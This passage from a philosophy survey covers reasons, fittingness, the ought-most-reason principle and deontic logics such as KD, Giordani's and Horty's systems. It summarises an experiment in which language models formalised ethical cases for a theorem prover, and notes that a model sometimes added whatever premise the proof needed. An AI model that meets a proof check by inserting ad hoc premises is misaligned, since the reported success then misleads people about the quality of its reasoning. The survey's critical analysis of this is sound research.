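McHugh and Way think that each attitude has its own standard of fittingness. A belief is fitting only if it is true. Admiration fits people who have enough of certain qualities, such as humility and concern for others. The demon lacks these qualities, and his threat doesn't change that.

McHugh and Way explain reasons in terms of reasoning, which is any move from some responses, such as beliefs and intentions, to a further response that one bases on them. They think the point of reasoning is to gain more fitting attitudes. So a pattern of reasoning is good if it preserves fittingness, meaning that if the starting responses are fitting then, other things equal, so is the conclusion. This extends the familiar idea that good deduction never leads from truths to a falsehood. On this account, a reason for a response is a premise of a good pattern of reasoning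 that leads from fitting responses to that response.

The starting responses have to be fitting because people can reason well from unfitting ones. Someone who intends to kill everyone, and believes that only a nuclear weapon would do it, may reason well in forming an intention to get one. But his original intention isn't fitting, so he has no reason to get the weapon.

The account applies to Nora's lunch as follows.

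1. Nora believes that she promised to meet her friend. The belief is true, so it is fitting.
2. It is good reasoning to move from that belief to an intention to go, because other things equal such an intention is fitting. So the promise is a reason to go.
3. In the same way, the fact that she would enjoy the television is a reason to stay at home.
4. One reason outweighs another if it is good reasoning to move from both beliefs together to what the first supports, and not to what the second supports. From the promise and the television together, it is good reasoning to conclude in going and not in staying. So the promise outweighs the television.
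5. An act is permissible if one has at least as weighty reasons to do it as not to do it. Nora's reasons for staying are weaker, so she may not stay, and she ought to go.

If Nora comes upon the road accident and believes that someone may die without her help, the reasoning from her promise is no longer good. But Way (2017), in *Reasons as Premises of Good Reasoning*, points out that the pattern of reasoning is still good, though defeasible, like the inference from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety flies". So the promise is still a reason, as Ross thought.

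Other philosophers allow for outweighed reasons by weakening the conclusion, so that a reason to do something is a premise of good reasoning that concludes in a desire to do it. Way objects that this doesn't work for reasons for belief. Suppose Betty says that Billy spent the evening at home, but several witnesses place him at the scene of a crime. Her testimony is some reason to believe that he stayed in, but someone who reasons well needn't want to believe it.

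McHugh and Way have to add two restrictions. The move from "grass is green" to "79 is prime" preserves fittingness, but only because 79 couldn't fail to be prime. They exclude it by requiring that someone could reach the conclusion by following the pattern with some sensitivity to the fact that it preserves fittingness. Nobody could do that here without already knowing that 79 is prime. They also require that the pattern have no hidden intermediate step. If reliable Jane says that Jill is admirable, one can reason to admiring Jill only by first believing that she is admirable, so Jane's remark isn't itself a reason to admire her. The same restriction excludes a newspaper's statement that a minister ought to resign, which was a difficult case for Kearns and Star.

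These restrictions are probably not enough. The discussion note *Fittingness and Good Reasoning* argues that some transitions preserve fittingness but aren't good reasoning. In *Getting Attitudes Right*, Howard considers someone who doesn't know what water is made of but infers that a liquid is water from the premise that it is H2O. McHugh and Way say that the reasoning is good but she carries it out incompetently. Howard finds it more natural to say that it is good only for someone who knows what water is. That seems right, but if the quality of reasoning depends on what a person knows, then so do her reasons, and the account no longer captures reasons she is unaware of.

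The account works best for the demon, because it explains Parfit and Skorupski's claim that his threat is a reason only to want to admire him. Moving from the threat to a wish to admire him preserves fittingness, but moving from the threat to admiration doesn't. The account also explains why nobody has a reason for a headache, since a headache can't be the conclusion of reasoning. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Reasons or fittingness first?*, replies that value is no harder to explain if reasons come first.

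McHugh and Way first explained permissibility by comparing the weights of reasons, which in effect makes the ought-most-reason principle a definition. This explanation also brings back the problem of optional good acts, such as Anna's giving away her income. In their later book, *Getting Things Right*, a person ought to do something, roughly, if the intention to do it is the only conclusion she could reach by good reasoning from the relevant facts. The principle then follows from their account, because good reasoning determines both which reasons are weightier and what one ought to do.

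### What fittingness is

The main worry is that fittingness is obscure. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen put it as a dilemma. If we leave fittingness unexplained, we have explained value in terms of something at least as troublesome. If we say that an attitude is fitting when it suits the value of its object, our explanation of value is circular.

McHugh and Way accept that fittingness has no definition in other normative terms, but argue that people already have the notion and don't confuse it with value. If a demon will kill you unless you believe that the moon is made of cheese, you may be tempted to say that you have a reason to believe it, but not that the belief is fitting. The value of the proposition can't explain why the belief isn't fitting, since true propositions needn't be valuable either.

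They also reject the idea that a fitting attitude is simply an accurate one. That idea works for belief, but an intention or a hope doesn't obviously represent anything accurately or inaccurately. Also, if admiring someone meant representing her as good, explaining goodness in terms of fitting admiration would again be circular.

Their positive suggestion, which they call speculative, is that an attitude's role in reasoning sets its standard. The belief that there is beer in the fridge leads people to want to go to the fridge and to intend to fetch a glass. Whether these responses are fitting depends on whether there is beer there, so truth is the standard for belief. This is helpful, but it assumes that some responses are fitting. It also leaves room to doubt that fittingness is a single relation. A brave rescuer deserves admiration, but truths don't deserve belief, and it is hard to say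 what fitting admiration and fitting belief share beyond the word "fitting".

Another worry is that fittingness doesn't matter enough to be basic, since stopping the world from exploding is surely more important than having fitting attitudes. The blog post *Fittingness and normativity (2014)* answers that this is itself a claim about what is fitting, because it is fitting to care more about saving the world than about having true beliefs.

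Friendship poses a problem for explaining value in terms of fittingness. Sam prefers that his friend Sarah escape danger rather than Steven, a stranger. His preference seems fitting, though Sarah's escape would be no better than Steven's. McHugh and Way therefore say that one thing is better than another if it is fitting for a *neutral* person to prefer it, and that a person is neutral between two things if any preference between them that is fitting for him is fitting for everyone. Howard imagines a world that contains only Sam, Sarah and Steven, all of them friends of Sarah's. Everyone's preference for her escape is then fitting, so Sam counts as neutral and her escape counts as better. But a preference can be biased even if everyone shares it. One could exclude this case by requiring that the preference be fitting for everyone in any possible circumstances, but Howard thinks that a full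 solution would require giving up the idea that fit is a match between an attitude and its object.

### Reasons that come from value

Another option is to treat value as the basic notion. Kiesewetter (2022), in *Are All Practical Reasons Based on Value?*, quotes Barry Maguire's version, on which a reason for an option is a fact about its promoting some state of affairs, provided that the state of affairs is valuable. For example, the fact that a visit would cheer up Nora's sister is a reason for Nora to visit, if cheerfulness is valuable. Maguire argues in *The Value-Based Theory of Reasons* that this accounts elegantly for several puzzling features of reasons, including their weights and the way they overlap. The weight of a reason could reflect how much value is at stake, and two reasons could overlap because they concern the same good.

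Promises are the obvious test of whether all practical reasons are based on value. Suppose that Nora's friend has forgotten about the lunch and would be just as happy eating alone. Going would promote nothing much, but Nora's promise still seems to be a reason to go. According to *Are all practical reasons based on value?*, Downes's short summary of the paper, Kiesewetter's other test cases are following orders and distributing things fairly. If an officer orders a soldier to take one of two equally good roads, the order seems to give the soldier a reason to take that road, though nothing is better if he does.

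A defender can say that kept promises, obeyed orders and fair shares are valuable states of affairs. But if reasons come from promoting value, Nora would then have a stronger reason to break her promise than to keep it whenever breaking it would lead two strangers to keep theirs. Consequentialists face the same problem about killing one person to prevent two murders. The defender could instead say that keeping a promise is valuable in itself, as an act, whatever it promotes. But it seems natural to explain this value by the fact that Nora promised, and then her promise seems enough to explain her reason without any appeal to value.

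Wolf (2015), in *Where the Reasons Come From*, tries to answer this complaint. Suppose that heavy traffic is a reason to leave early for the airport. We can explain why by saying either that the traffic would make you miss your flight or that it would be good to catch it, but counting both would be double-counting. Followers of Scanlon keep the plain fact and drop the value, because they think the plain fact is enough. Wolf replies that facts about traffic themselves result from lower-level facts, which are also enough. By the same argument, we would have to replace the traffic with smaller and smaller physical details, until our reasons were facts that nobody could act on. This reply shows that a lower-level explanation doesn't always make a higher-level one redundant, but it doesn't show that the value is the deeper reason.

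Wolf's positive argument is that nothing can be a reason for someone unless it could motivate her, and that people are motivated only by what they see some value in. He concludes that all reasons come from value. But even if both premises are true, they show only that Nora must *see* some value in keeping her promise, and she could see value in it because she already recognises a reason to keep it.

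Way also objects to the view that whatever makes something good is a reason for it. It might be good for someone to be a little taller or to have turquoise hair, so on this view there could be a reason to be taller. But nobody has a reason to be taller, though they may have a reason to want to be. Defenders can restrict the theory to things that people do or have for reasons, but Way complains that this stipulates the limit without explaining it. McHugh and Way's account explains it, since being tall can't be the conclusion of reasoning.

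If value is the basic normative notion, the ought-most-reason principle follows from two claims: that people ought to do what is best, and that a reason is as weighty as the value it concerns. The best act is then also the one with most reason behind it. But on this view reasons don't explain what people ought to do, because value explains both the reasons and the ought. If people sometimes ought to keep a promise and value can't explain why, the derivation fails.

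### Whether "reason" names one notion

All these accounts assume that there is one notion of a normative reason to explain, which Wedgwood denies in *The Pitfalls of 'Reasons'*. Some philosophers, such as Broome, take reasons to be facts that help explain what a person ought to do. Others take them to be considerations that would move someone who deliberated ideally. Defenders of the reasons-first view, including Raz and Schroeder, usually expect the same facts to fit both descriptions, but Wedgwood thinks that nothing fits both.

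In one of Wedgwood's examples, a man who will die in agony within weeks asks you to kill him, knowing that his death now would save many innocent people. Wedgwood doubts that there is any reason against it. So even in ordinary cases, the explanation of why killing is wrong must be more complicated, such as that it gravely harms an innocent person who hasn't consented, with no good result that could justify it. Yet the bare thought "that would be killing him" rightly stops most people. One can reply that the man's request cancels the reason against killing him, as Nora's friend can cancel Nora's promise by releasing her from it. In ordinary cases, the bare fact that an act would be killing someone could then both explain why it is wrong and be the consideration that rightly stops people.

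His argument from uncertainty is harder to resist. Only facts explain facts, so a reason that explains what one ought to do must be true. But suppose Jill thinks it equally likely that drug B would cure her patient and that drug C would. Only one of these propositions is true, yet she is guided equally by both when she chooses drug A. Wedgwood holds that people in her position respond to their uncertainty directly, without forming beliefs about it. The natural alternative is that she responds to a further fact, that she is 50 per cent confident in each proposition. He objects that people acted sensibly under uncertainty long before anyone had a precise concept of degrees of confidence.

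He adds that philosophers confuse what a theorist must know with what the person herself must know. Someone can be rational without knowing what makes her so, just as she can speak grammatically without knowing any grammar.

Wedgwood concludes that "reason" expresses a family of concepts, which vary with the sense of "ought" that a reason helps to explain or the kind of ideal deliberation it belongs to. To tell them apart we have to mention "ought" or "good", so none of them is basic. He also points out that ancient Greek has words for "good" and "ought" but none for a normative reason.

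The evidence from Greek is weak, because people can weigh considerations without having a noun for them. The point about telling reasons apart applies in both directions, since we can distinguish moral reasons by the moral ought, or the moral ought by the reasons relevant to it. But Wedgwood's case still shows that the facts that explain what someone ought to do may not be the considerations that should guide her.

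The difference also affects the ought-most-reason principle. If reasons are whatever explains what one ought to do, the principle is close to a definition, and ought is the more basic notion. If reasons are the considerations that would move an ideal deliberator, they would always favour what she ought to do only by coincidence, unless something further connects good deliberation to right action.

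### Whether any notion comes first

*Who's on First?* (Wodak 2020) questions whether any normative notion is basic. Philosophers who argue about whether reasons, value or fittingness is basic mostly take it for granted that something is. Wodak's argument also applies to several other domains.

1. Philosophers should not take it for granted that one notion comes first in that other domain and argue only about which.
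2. If they shouldn't do this there, they shouldn't do it about normativity.

So they shouldn't do it about normativity.

The mind is his best example for the first premise. Nobody thinks philosophers of mind must choose between "beliefs first" and "desires first". Functionalists, who define mental states by their roles, can define belief and desire together, so that neither is prior. Physics is another example. Modern physics includes forces as well as particles, whereas Thales held that everything is water, and a "photons first" theory would have no chance.

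In support of the second premise, Wodak argues that anyone who treats normativity differently has to say what makes it special. Simplicity isn't enough, since functionalism is at least as simple as a theory that takes one mental notion as basic. It also isn't enough to show that we can *express* every normative truth using one notion. The logician Alonzo Church imagined a doctrine that explains all facts about women by facts about men and fatherhood. That doctrine might let us express every fact about women, but this would be no reason to believe that men are more basic than women.

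Wodak objects to assuming that one normative notion comes first. McHugh and Way call this a hypothesis, which isn't quite assuming it, and recommend it because the normative notions are so closely connected. But belief and desire are closely connected too, and that doesn't show that one of them comes first. If the hypothesis is still unproved, the success of fittingness over its rivals shows only that if any notion comes first, fittingness does. Wodak's argument isn't strong enough to prove that none does, but he claims mainly that we shouldn't assume one does, and that seems right. Anyone who puts one notion first has to do more than show that it beats the other candidates.

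He instead compares normativity with colour. A letter is red because it is scarlet, and coloured because it is red. It isn't scarlet by having some basic ingredient of colour plus something extra, the way a square is a rectangle with equal sides. Similarly, an act might have a normative status because it is wrong in some respect, and be wrong in that respect because it is unjust. Another act might have one because it is good for the person who does it, and be good for her because it is pleasant. In each case the specific property explains the more general one, and the explanations for different acts can end in different specific properties.

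Schroeder has objected that theories of this shape give only a list, with no more unity than "jade", a word that covers two different minerals. Wodak replies that red and blue form a unified family because they resemble each other, differing along dimensions such as hue and brightness. But he doesn't say what the corresponding dimensions of normativity are, so the comparison is incomplete.

Wodak raises two other difficulties himself. First, whatever is scarlet is red, but an act can have a feature that tends to make it right without being right, because that feature is outweighed. He suggests limiting the model to statuses that an act has in some respect. Second, nothing can be both red all over and blue all over, but a graceful rescue of a drowning child can be both morally and aesthetically good. He offers a reply, but isn't sure that it works.

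On this model, ought, most reason and value could be as separate as red, blue and green. It would then be a coincidence if people always ought to do what they have most reason to do. But Wodak allows that one normative notion can explain another without explaining all the rest. For example, reasons could explain what people ought to do but not what is admirable or good. The ought-most-reason principle could therefore be true, and even explanatory, without any one notion explaining all the others.

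## Writing the link between reasons and ought in modal logic

The ought-most-reason principle affects what follows from claims about reasons, whichever normative notion is most basic, if any is. Working out these consequences requires a logic of ought and a logic of reasons, and the two can't have the same laws.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic treats "it ought to be that" as an operator, O, which turns a statement p into the statement O(p). It adds two principles to ordinary logic. Here → means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not".

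- **K:** O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). Suppose it ought to be that if Nora goes to lunch, she books a table. If she ought to go, then she ought to book a table.
- **D:** O(p) → ¬O(¬p). If Nora ought to go, then it isn't the case that she ought not to go. This rules out conflicting oughts.

Under another rule, necessitation, every theorem of the logic ought to be the case. Logicians call the system KD after its two principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes it as the most cited and studied deontic logic. The system grew out of a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. Logicians often read O as "it is obligatory that", but the same principles are plausible for the weaker "ought".

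K and necessitation together imply a third principle, inheritance, the principle that if q follows logically from p, then O(q) follows from O(p). If q follows logically from p, then p → q is a theorem, so O(p → q) holds by necessitation. It then follows by K that if O(p), then O(q).

Logicians usually interpret the logic using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some worlds are acceptable, and O(p) is true when p holds in all the acceptable worlds. D is true because there is always at least one acceptable world. If Nora both ought to go and ought not to go, then in that world she both goes and does not go, which is impossible. Another version ranks the worlds and counts only the best as acceptable. It must assume that there is always a best world, which logicians call the Limit Assumption.

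### Why reasons need different laws

Let R(p) mean "there is a reason for p". D is false of R, because Nora's promise is a reason for her to go to lunch and the film on television is a reason for her not to go.

Dropping D isn't enough. If K and necessitation still held for R, a single conflict would give Nora a reason to do anything. "She goes" logically implies "if she doesn't go, she robs a bank", because in standard logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. So by inheritance, her reason to go would also be a reason for this conditional. By K, this reason and her reason not to go would give her a reason to rob a bank. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

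Giordani, in *Reason-based Deontic Logic*, considers two weaker principles. If there is a reason for something possible, there is a reason for whatever it entails (consistent closure). If there are reasons for two things that are possible together, there is a reason for doing both (consistent conjunction). These principles explain some useful inferences. For example, if Nora ought to take the bus or the train, and she has a reason not to take the bus, it seems to follow that she has a reason to take the train. But the two principles still lead to an explosion:

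1. Nora has a reason to go to lunch and a reason not to go.
2. If she goes, then she goes or robs a bank. So by consistent closure she has a reason to go or rob a bank.
3. It is possible for her to go or rob a bank without going. So by consistent conjunction she has a reason to do this: go or rob a bank, and not go.
4. The only way to do that is to rob a bank. So by consistent closure she has a reason to rob a bank.

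### Deriving the laws of ought from weights

The ought-most-reason principle explains how oughts can be consistent when reasons conflict. Conflicting reasons first combine into a weight for each option, and what one ought to do depends only on these weights.

Suppose someone has a finite number of options and will take exactly one of them. Each has a net weight, the balance of the reasons for and against it. An option is a p-option if p would be true if she took it, and the options are specific enough to settle whether p is true. We can then state the principle precisely:

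*It ought to be that p if and only if every option of greatest weight is a p-option.*

This is the best-worlds interpretation of standard deontic logic, with options instead of worlds and weights instead of a ranking of worlds. It has four consequences.

- **D holds.** A finite list of numbers has a greatest number, so at least one option has the greatest weight. If it ought to be that p and also ought to be that ¬p, then p would be both true and false if she took that option, which is impossible.
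- **K holds.** Suppose that O(p → q) and O(p). Then if she took any option of greatest weight, p would be true, and so would "if p, then q". So q would be true as well. This is the case for every option of greatest weight, so O(q).
- **A person ought to do a particular option exactly when it outweighs each alternative.** If option a outweighs each alternative, it is the only option of greatest weight, so she ought to do a. Conversely, if she ought to do a, then no other option has the greatest weight, so a outweighs each of them.
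- **A tie yields only a disjunctive ought.** If a and b tie for the greatest weight, it isn't true that she ought to do a, because b also has the greatest weight, and vice versa. But she ought to do a or b.

On Nora's free day, when her options had weights of 6, 7 and −2, she ought to visit her sister. Once the walk in the hills ties with the visit at 7, she ought to do one or the other, but neither in particular. The single-act reading of "most reason" contradicts D because it implies that she ought to drive to the coast and ought to visit her sister, when she can't do both.

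The proof of D depends on the number of options being finite. In Portmore's example, in which God will give you as many days in heaven as the number you think of, no option has the greatest weight. Every option of greatest weight is then trivially a p-option, whatever p is. So the definition implies that everything ought to be the case, including contradictions. To avoid this, it needs the Limit Assumption, which the heaven case violates.

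The proofs don't depend on the weights being numbers. Sartre's student can't rank fighting against staying with his mother, but we can replace "options of greatest weight" with "options that no other option outweighs". There is at least one such option as long as there are finitely many options and outweighing is transitive and never goes in a circle. D and K then hold as before, and a person still ought to do an option exactly when it outweighs each alternative. If a is the only option that nothing outweighs, then moving from any other option to heavier ones eventually leads to a, so by transitivity a outweighs that option. The student therefore ought to fight or stay with his mother, but neither is an option that he ought to do.

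The principle preserves inheritance, so it implies, as Portmore holds, that if Dr Singh ought to give both drugs, she ought to give drug A. An actualist, who denies this, would have to reject inheritance or exclude from the options any course of action that the person wouldn't complete.

The weights come from outside the logic. Some logicians instead derive the ranking of options from the reasons. Yan and He's *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) represents reasons as propositions ranked by importance. One outcome is better than another if it makes true some important proposition that the other doesn't, and the other has no advantage of equal or greater importance. In their example, John could lose weight by doing sports or by taking pills that have side effects. Avoiding side effects is the most important proposition, so to lose weight he ought to do sports. However, this approach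 can't represent reasons that add up. If avoiding the $25 toll is more important than the film and than the meal, then on this ranking the film and the meal together can't justify the toll.

### Oughts that no reason seems to support

Many philosophers think that every ought rests on a reason. Standard deontic logic makes this hard to maintain, because it implies some oughts that no reason seems to support.

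The first problem is that every tautology ought to be the case. Nora will either go to lunch or not, so she does one or the other on every option of greatest weight. But nothing seems to count in favour of her going or not going. The encyclopedia adds that it seems possible for there to be no obligations, as perhaps there were none before any rational agents existed. McNamara and Prakken note in *Introduction* that von Wright rejected necessitation because it makes tautologies obligatory. The result is less strange if O only means that something ought to be the case, whether or not anyone ought to do it, since perhaps it ought to be the case that contradictions are false. But the ought-most-reason principle is about what people ought to do.

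A simple repair is to add to the definition that at least one of the person's options must not be a p-option. It then isn't true that Nora ought to go or not go, because she has no option on which this is false. D and K still hold, K because any option that makes "if p, then q" false also makes q false, so q meets the new condition. We lose only necessitation and the part of inheritance that leads to things the person can't avoid. The repair also deals with Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then by inheritance it ought to be that Smith has been robbed. With the new condition, this doesn't follow if the robbery is in the past, because none of Jones's options can change it.

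Ross's paradox, named after the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, not W. D. Ross, is harder to repair. If you ought to post a letter, then by inheritance you ought to post it or burn it. You post the letter on every option of greatest weight, so on every such option you post it or burn it. Requiring that you also have an option on which you do neither makes no difference, since you could leave the letter on your desk.

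Hansen explains in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that Ross first raised the problem in 1941, for commands. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen had suggested deriving one command from another by taking the statement that describes the first command's fulfilment, deriving a second statement from it, and turning that second statement into a command. Ross used their method to derive "Post the letter or burn it!" from "Post the letter!" Someone who burned the letter would then have obeyed a command that followed from the one he was given.

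Philosophers disagree about whether this matters. Von Wright at first found the inference odd, but later thought it not paradoxical. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen thought it no stranger than the fact that "p or q" follows from p. One explanation of why the inference seems odd is that if you know someone ought to post a letter, it is misleading to say only that he ought to post it or burn it, even if that is true.

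Hansen describes a reading on which the inference is harmless, where "it ought to be that p" means that p is necessary for meeting every demand. If you have to post the letter to meet every demand, then you have to post it or burn it, but it doesn't follow that burning it would be enough. The definition in terms of weights fits this reading because it requires p to be true on every best option but allows that some ways of making p true aren't best.

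This explains why the inference is valid, but not how every ought could rest on a reason. Suppose the letter is a job application. The fact that you want the job is a reason to post it, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to post it or burn it. A defender could say that an ought may rest on a reason for something else that entails what you ought to do. This seems right for many oughts. If you have to leave the house to post the letter, your reason for leaving depends on your reason for posting it. But leaving the house helps you post the letter, whereas making it true that you post it or burn it doesn't.

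One could instead restrict inheritance. Sven Danielsson proposed, roughly, that if you ought to do A and B, you ought to do A only if A and B are independent, so that B could be true without A, and both could be false. This blocks the usual derivation of Ross's paradox. Hansen shows that the paradox comes back as soon as you have another, unrelated obligation. Suppose you ought to write the letter and also ought to post it. "You write it and post it" is logically equivalent to the conjunction of two statements:

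- You post it or burn it.
- You write it, and you either post it or don't burn it.

These are independent in Danielsson's sense. If you wrote the letter and left it on your desk, the second would be true and the first false. If you never wrote it, both would be false. So Danielsson's rule implies that you ought to post it or burn it after all. The derivation works only because the logic lets us replace any statement with a logically equivalent one.

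### Giordani's consistent oughts from conflicting reasons

Giordani keeps standard deontic logic for ought and gives reasons a separate logic with three kinds of reason. Basic reasons, such as a promise, are the starting points. Combined reasons join basic reasons when what they support is jointly possible. Derivative reasons support anything that follows from what a basic or combined reason supports.

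This prevents the explosion. Nora's reason to go to lunch gives her a derivative reason to go to lunch or rob a bank. But derivative reasons don't combine with other reasons, so this one can't combine with her reason not to go to give her a reason to rob a bank. Consistent conjunction holds for combined reasons and consistent closure for derivative ones, but neither kind satisfies both principles.

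Giordani represents what a reason supports as a set of possible states. A person's strong reasons are those left after she has weighed all her reasons. It ought to be that p when every strong reason can be strengthened to a strong reason for p. That is, for anything a strong reason supports, some strong reason supports a more specific version of it that entails p.

In Giordani's example, Alice has promised Bob that she will dine with him, and has promised Carl the same. The promises are equally important, but she would rather not dine with both together, because Bob dislikes Carl. If she has no other preference, she ought to dine with at least one of them, but there isn't a particular one she ought to dine with. If she would rather dine with Bob because she is interested in him, that preference changes which reasons are strong, and she ought to dine with Bob and not Carl.

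Giordani's model for the first version has only three states, in which Alice dines with only Bob, with only Carl or with both. She dines with at least one of them in every state, so the conclusion that she ought to do so is trivial, as it would be for a tautology. The conclusion still holds, and becomes substantive, if we add a state in which she eats alone. Her reason not to dine with both is compatible with eating alone, but she can combine it with her promise to Bob to get a more specific reason to dine with only him. No reason supports eating alone in particular.

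Giordani proves that ought obeys K and D in this system, along with two further principles about oughts that apply to other oughts. So oughts never conflict, although the reasons behind them can. The system also guarantees that every ought rests on at least a derivative reason, partly because Giordani stipulates that there is a basic reason for whatever is settled, on the ground that people should always take settled facts into account. But a reason to take into account that Nora will go or not go isn't the same as a reason to make it true. The system also implies that you have a derivative reason to post the letter or burn it. Anyone who finds that odd will think that calling the reason derivative doesn't solve the problem.

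A more important limitation is that the system doesn't determine which reasons are strong. Giordani takes the result of weighing as given, and admits that this makes the system more flexible but less transparent. So the system doesn't contain the ought-most-reason principle, although the two are compatible. Suppose a person's reasons combine to support taking one of the options of greatest weight, and this is her only strong reason apart from the trivial one for what is settled. Then Giordani's definition of ought gives the same results as the definition in terms of weights.

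### When equivalent acts have different reasons

Giordani's system still allows replacing one statement with another that is true in the same states. Faroldi (2017), in *A Hyperintensional Logical Framework for Deontic Reasons*, rejects this step, which Hansen's argument relies on. He argues that "there is a reason for" is hyperintensional, meaning that replacing the statement it applies to with a necessarily equivalent one can change whether the result is true. The full paper, *A hyperintensional logical framework for deontic reasons* (2019), supports this with arguments from the nature of reasons, from substitution and from explanatory power.

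An example shows why the idea is appealing. "Nora goes to lunch" is equivalent to "Nora goes to lunch and it is snowing in Peru, or she goes to lunch and it isn't snowing in Peru". Her promise is a reason for her to go to lunch, but it is much less natural to call it a reason for the disjunction, since the weather in Peru has nothing to do with her promise.

Faroldi's logic is a kind of justification logic. As Faroldi, Rohani and Studer explain, the first such logic was Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs, which replaced a modal operator with explicit justifications. Instead of O(p), a justification logic has formulas such as t : p, which *Deontic obligations in justification logic* reads as "p is obligatory for the reason t". These formulas show which reason supports what. In Ross's case, the reason to post the letter needn't also be a reason to post it or burn it. Justification logics often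 let one construct a reason for the weaker conclusion, but it is a different, more complex reason. So even if you ought to post the letter or burn it, your original reason to post it doesn't support burning it.

This is a better account of Ross's paradox than restricting inheritance, because it doesn't depend on finding exactly the right restriction. But some equivalences do seem to preserve reasons. If Alice has a reason to dine with Bob and Carl, she surely has the same reason to dine with Carl and Bob. The logic has to specify which equivalences preserve reasons, or it will be too weak for ordinary reasoning.

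The other drawback concerns the ought-most-reason principle. If two descriptions are necessarily equivalent, nobody can do what one describes without doing what the other describes. It is hard to believe that a person could have more reason to do one than the other, or that they ought to do only one. The most plausible answer is that facts favour acts under particular descriptions, while weights belong to the options themselves. The logic of reasons would then be hyperintensional, but the logic of most reason and ought would not. Faroldi and Tudor Protopopescu's later paper on deriving the all-things-considered ought from reasons in justification logic appeared in the proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023).

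### A premise or part of the logic

There are two ways to put the ought-most-reason principle into a formal system. One is to add it as a premise, by introducing an operator M, "there is most reason for it to be that", and the bridge principle M(p) → O(p). The other is to build the principle into the meaning of O, as the definition in terms of weights does.

If the principle is a premise, only the premises constrain M. Together with D, the principle implies that there can't be most reason for both p and ¬p, but nothing follows about ties or about what outweighs what unless we add more premises. If the principle is built in, all of this follows from the definition, but a disputed claim in ethics becomes a matter of logic. Someone who thinks that a person may have most reason to give away half her income without having any duty to do so could reject a premise and keep the rest of the logic.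 If the principle is part of the meaning of O, the same objector has to say that O doesn't mean "ought".

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026), a paper in artificial intelligence, compares these approaches experimentally. It distinguishes "logic-external" reasoning, which adds normative rules as axioms, from "logic-internal" reasoning, in which the rules belong to the logic. For example, first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", needs an extra axiom to derive that if you are obliged to submit an assignment, you are permitted to submit it. In KD, this follows from axiom D.

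Farjami and colleagues wrote 103 cases, 47 of them about bioethics. Each has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how the premises lead to the conclusion. A language model, either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V1, translated the case into a logic, and the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model revised the explanation and tried again, up to three times. They tested first-order logic, KD and two logics of conditional obligation, which have an operator for "if q, it ought to be that p". One of these two, DDLE, ranks worlds from best to worst. The other, developed by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, distinguishes what one ideally ought to do from what one ought to do given the actual circumstances. The table shows the percentage of cases that ended in a valid proof.

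| Logic | DeepSeek-V1, all cases | GPT-4o, all cases | GPT-4o, bioethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 42.72 | 39.81 | 12.77 |
| KD | 76.70 | 77.67 | 76.60 |
| DDLE | 60.19 | 51.46 | 38.30 |
| Carmo and Jones | 61.17 | 74.76 | 82.98 |

GPT-4o did best with KD, succeeding in 80 cases (77.67 per cent), compared with 41 for first-order logic. KD's lead over Carmo and Jones's logic was only three cases, and in bioethics Carmo and Jones's logic led by three. First-order logic did best on common-sense reasoning, but there were only ten such cases. Both language models are old by late 2026, so the figures are useful for comparing the logics but don't measure what current AI can do.

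A success can also rest on bad reasoning, because it requires only that the conclusion follow from the premises and the explanation, and the model could add whatever the proof needed to the explanation. In one case, a patient whose fever has left him severely confused refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. Respect for autonomy would normally make his refusal a reason not to treat him, but he isn't competent, so this reason is undercut. The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment. With KD, GPT-4o added the premise that you ought to give the treatment when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against is undercut. This is a bridge principle, and KD was supposed to make such additions less necessary.

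In an appendix, Farjami and colleagues explain why this happened. None of the four logics has an operator for reasons. In first-order logic, "is a reason for" was an ordinary predicate. In KD, a single letter stood for the whole claim that the patient's refusal is a reason not to treat him, so nothing in the logic connected that claim with what one ought to do. In DDLE, the model first expressed the reason as a conditional obligation, but went back to a single letter when it revised the explanation. The model kept the reasons as conditional obligations only in Carmo and Jones's logic, which was also the only logic in which it reached a valid proof in this case. Farjami and colleagues conclude that when a model uses the deontic operators to express reasons, the theorems of the logic can supply part of the connection between most reason and ought that people would otherwise have to supply by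 hand.

Even so, a conditional obligation isn't quite a reason. "If the patient refuses, you ought not to treat him" and "if treatment would save his life, you ought to treat him" both have true conditions. If we could always infer an obligation from a conditional obligation and its condition, you both ought to treat him and ought not to, contrary to D. The model avoided this by adding that the obligation to help takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. That settles this conflict, but with a rule written for the case rather than a general account of how one reason defeats another.

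## Deriving oughts from reasons in default logic

Default logic offers a general account of how one reason defeats another. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced it in 1980 to handle rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". In *Reasons as Defaults*, the philosopher Horty (2012) turned it into a theory of how reasons determine what people ought to do.

In default logic, unlike standard logic, a new premise can remove a conclusion. If you know only that Tweety is a bird, you may conclude that Tweety flies, but you should withdraw that conclusion if you learn that Tweety is a penguin. Reasons for action work the same way. Given only her promise, Nora ought to go to lunch, but given both her promise and the road accident, she ought not to.

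### Facts, rules and priorities

Horty's theory starts from three things.

- **Background facts** are statements that are already settled, such as that Nora promised.
- **Default rules** have the form X → Y, where X is the premise and Y the conclusion. For beliefs, this means roughly "if X, then normally Y". For actions, it means that X counts in favour of Y. The arrow isn't the "if ... then" of principle K. "If Nora promised, she goes to lunch" is false if she promised and stayed at home, but her staying at home doesn't refute the rule.
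- **A priority order** ranks some rules above others. If one rule is stronger than a second and the second is stronger than a third, the first is stronger than the third. The order needn't rank every pair, so it can leave the reasons of Sartre's student unranked.

Nair and Horty describe several sources of priority. The rule about penguins has priority over the rule about birds because it is more specific. A meteorologist's forecast has priority over a passer-by's because she is more reliable, and a colonel's orders have priority over a major's because a colonel outranks a major.

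### Which rules are binding

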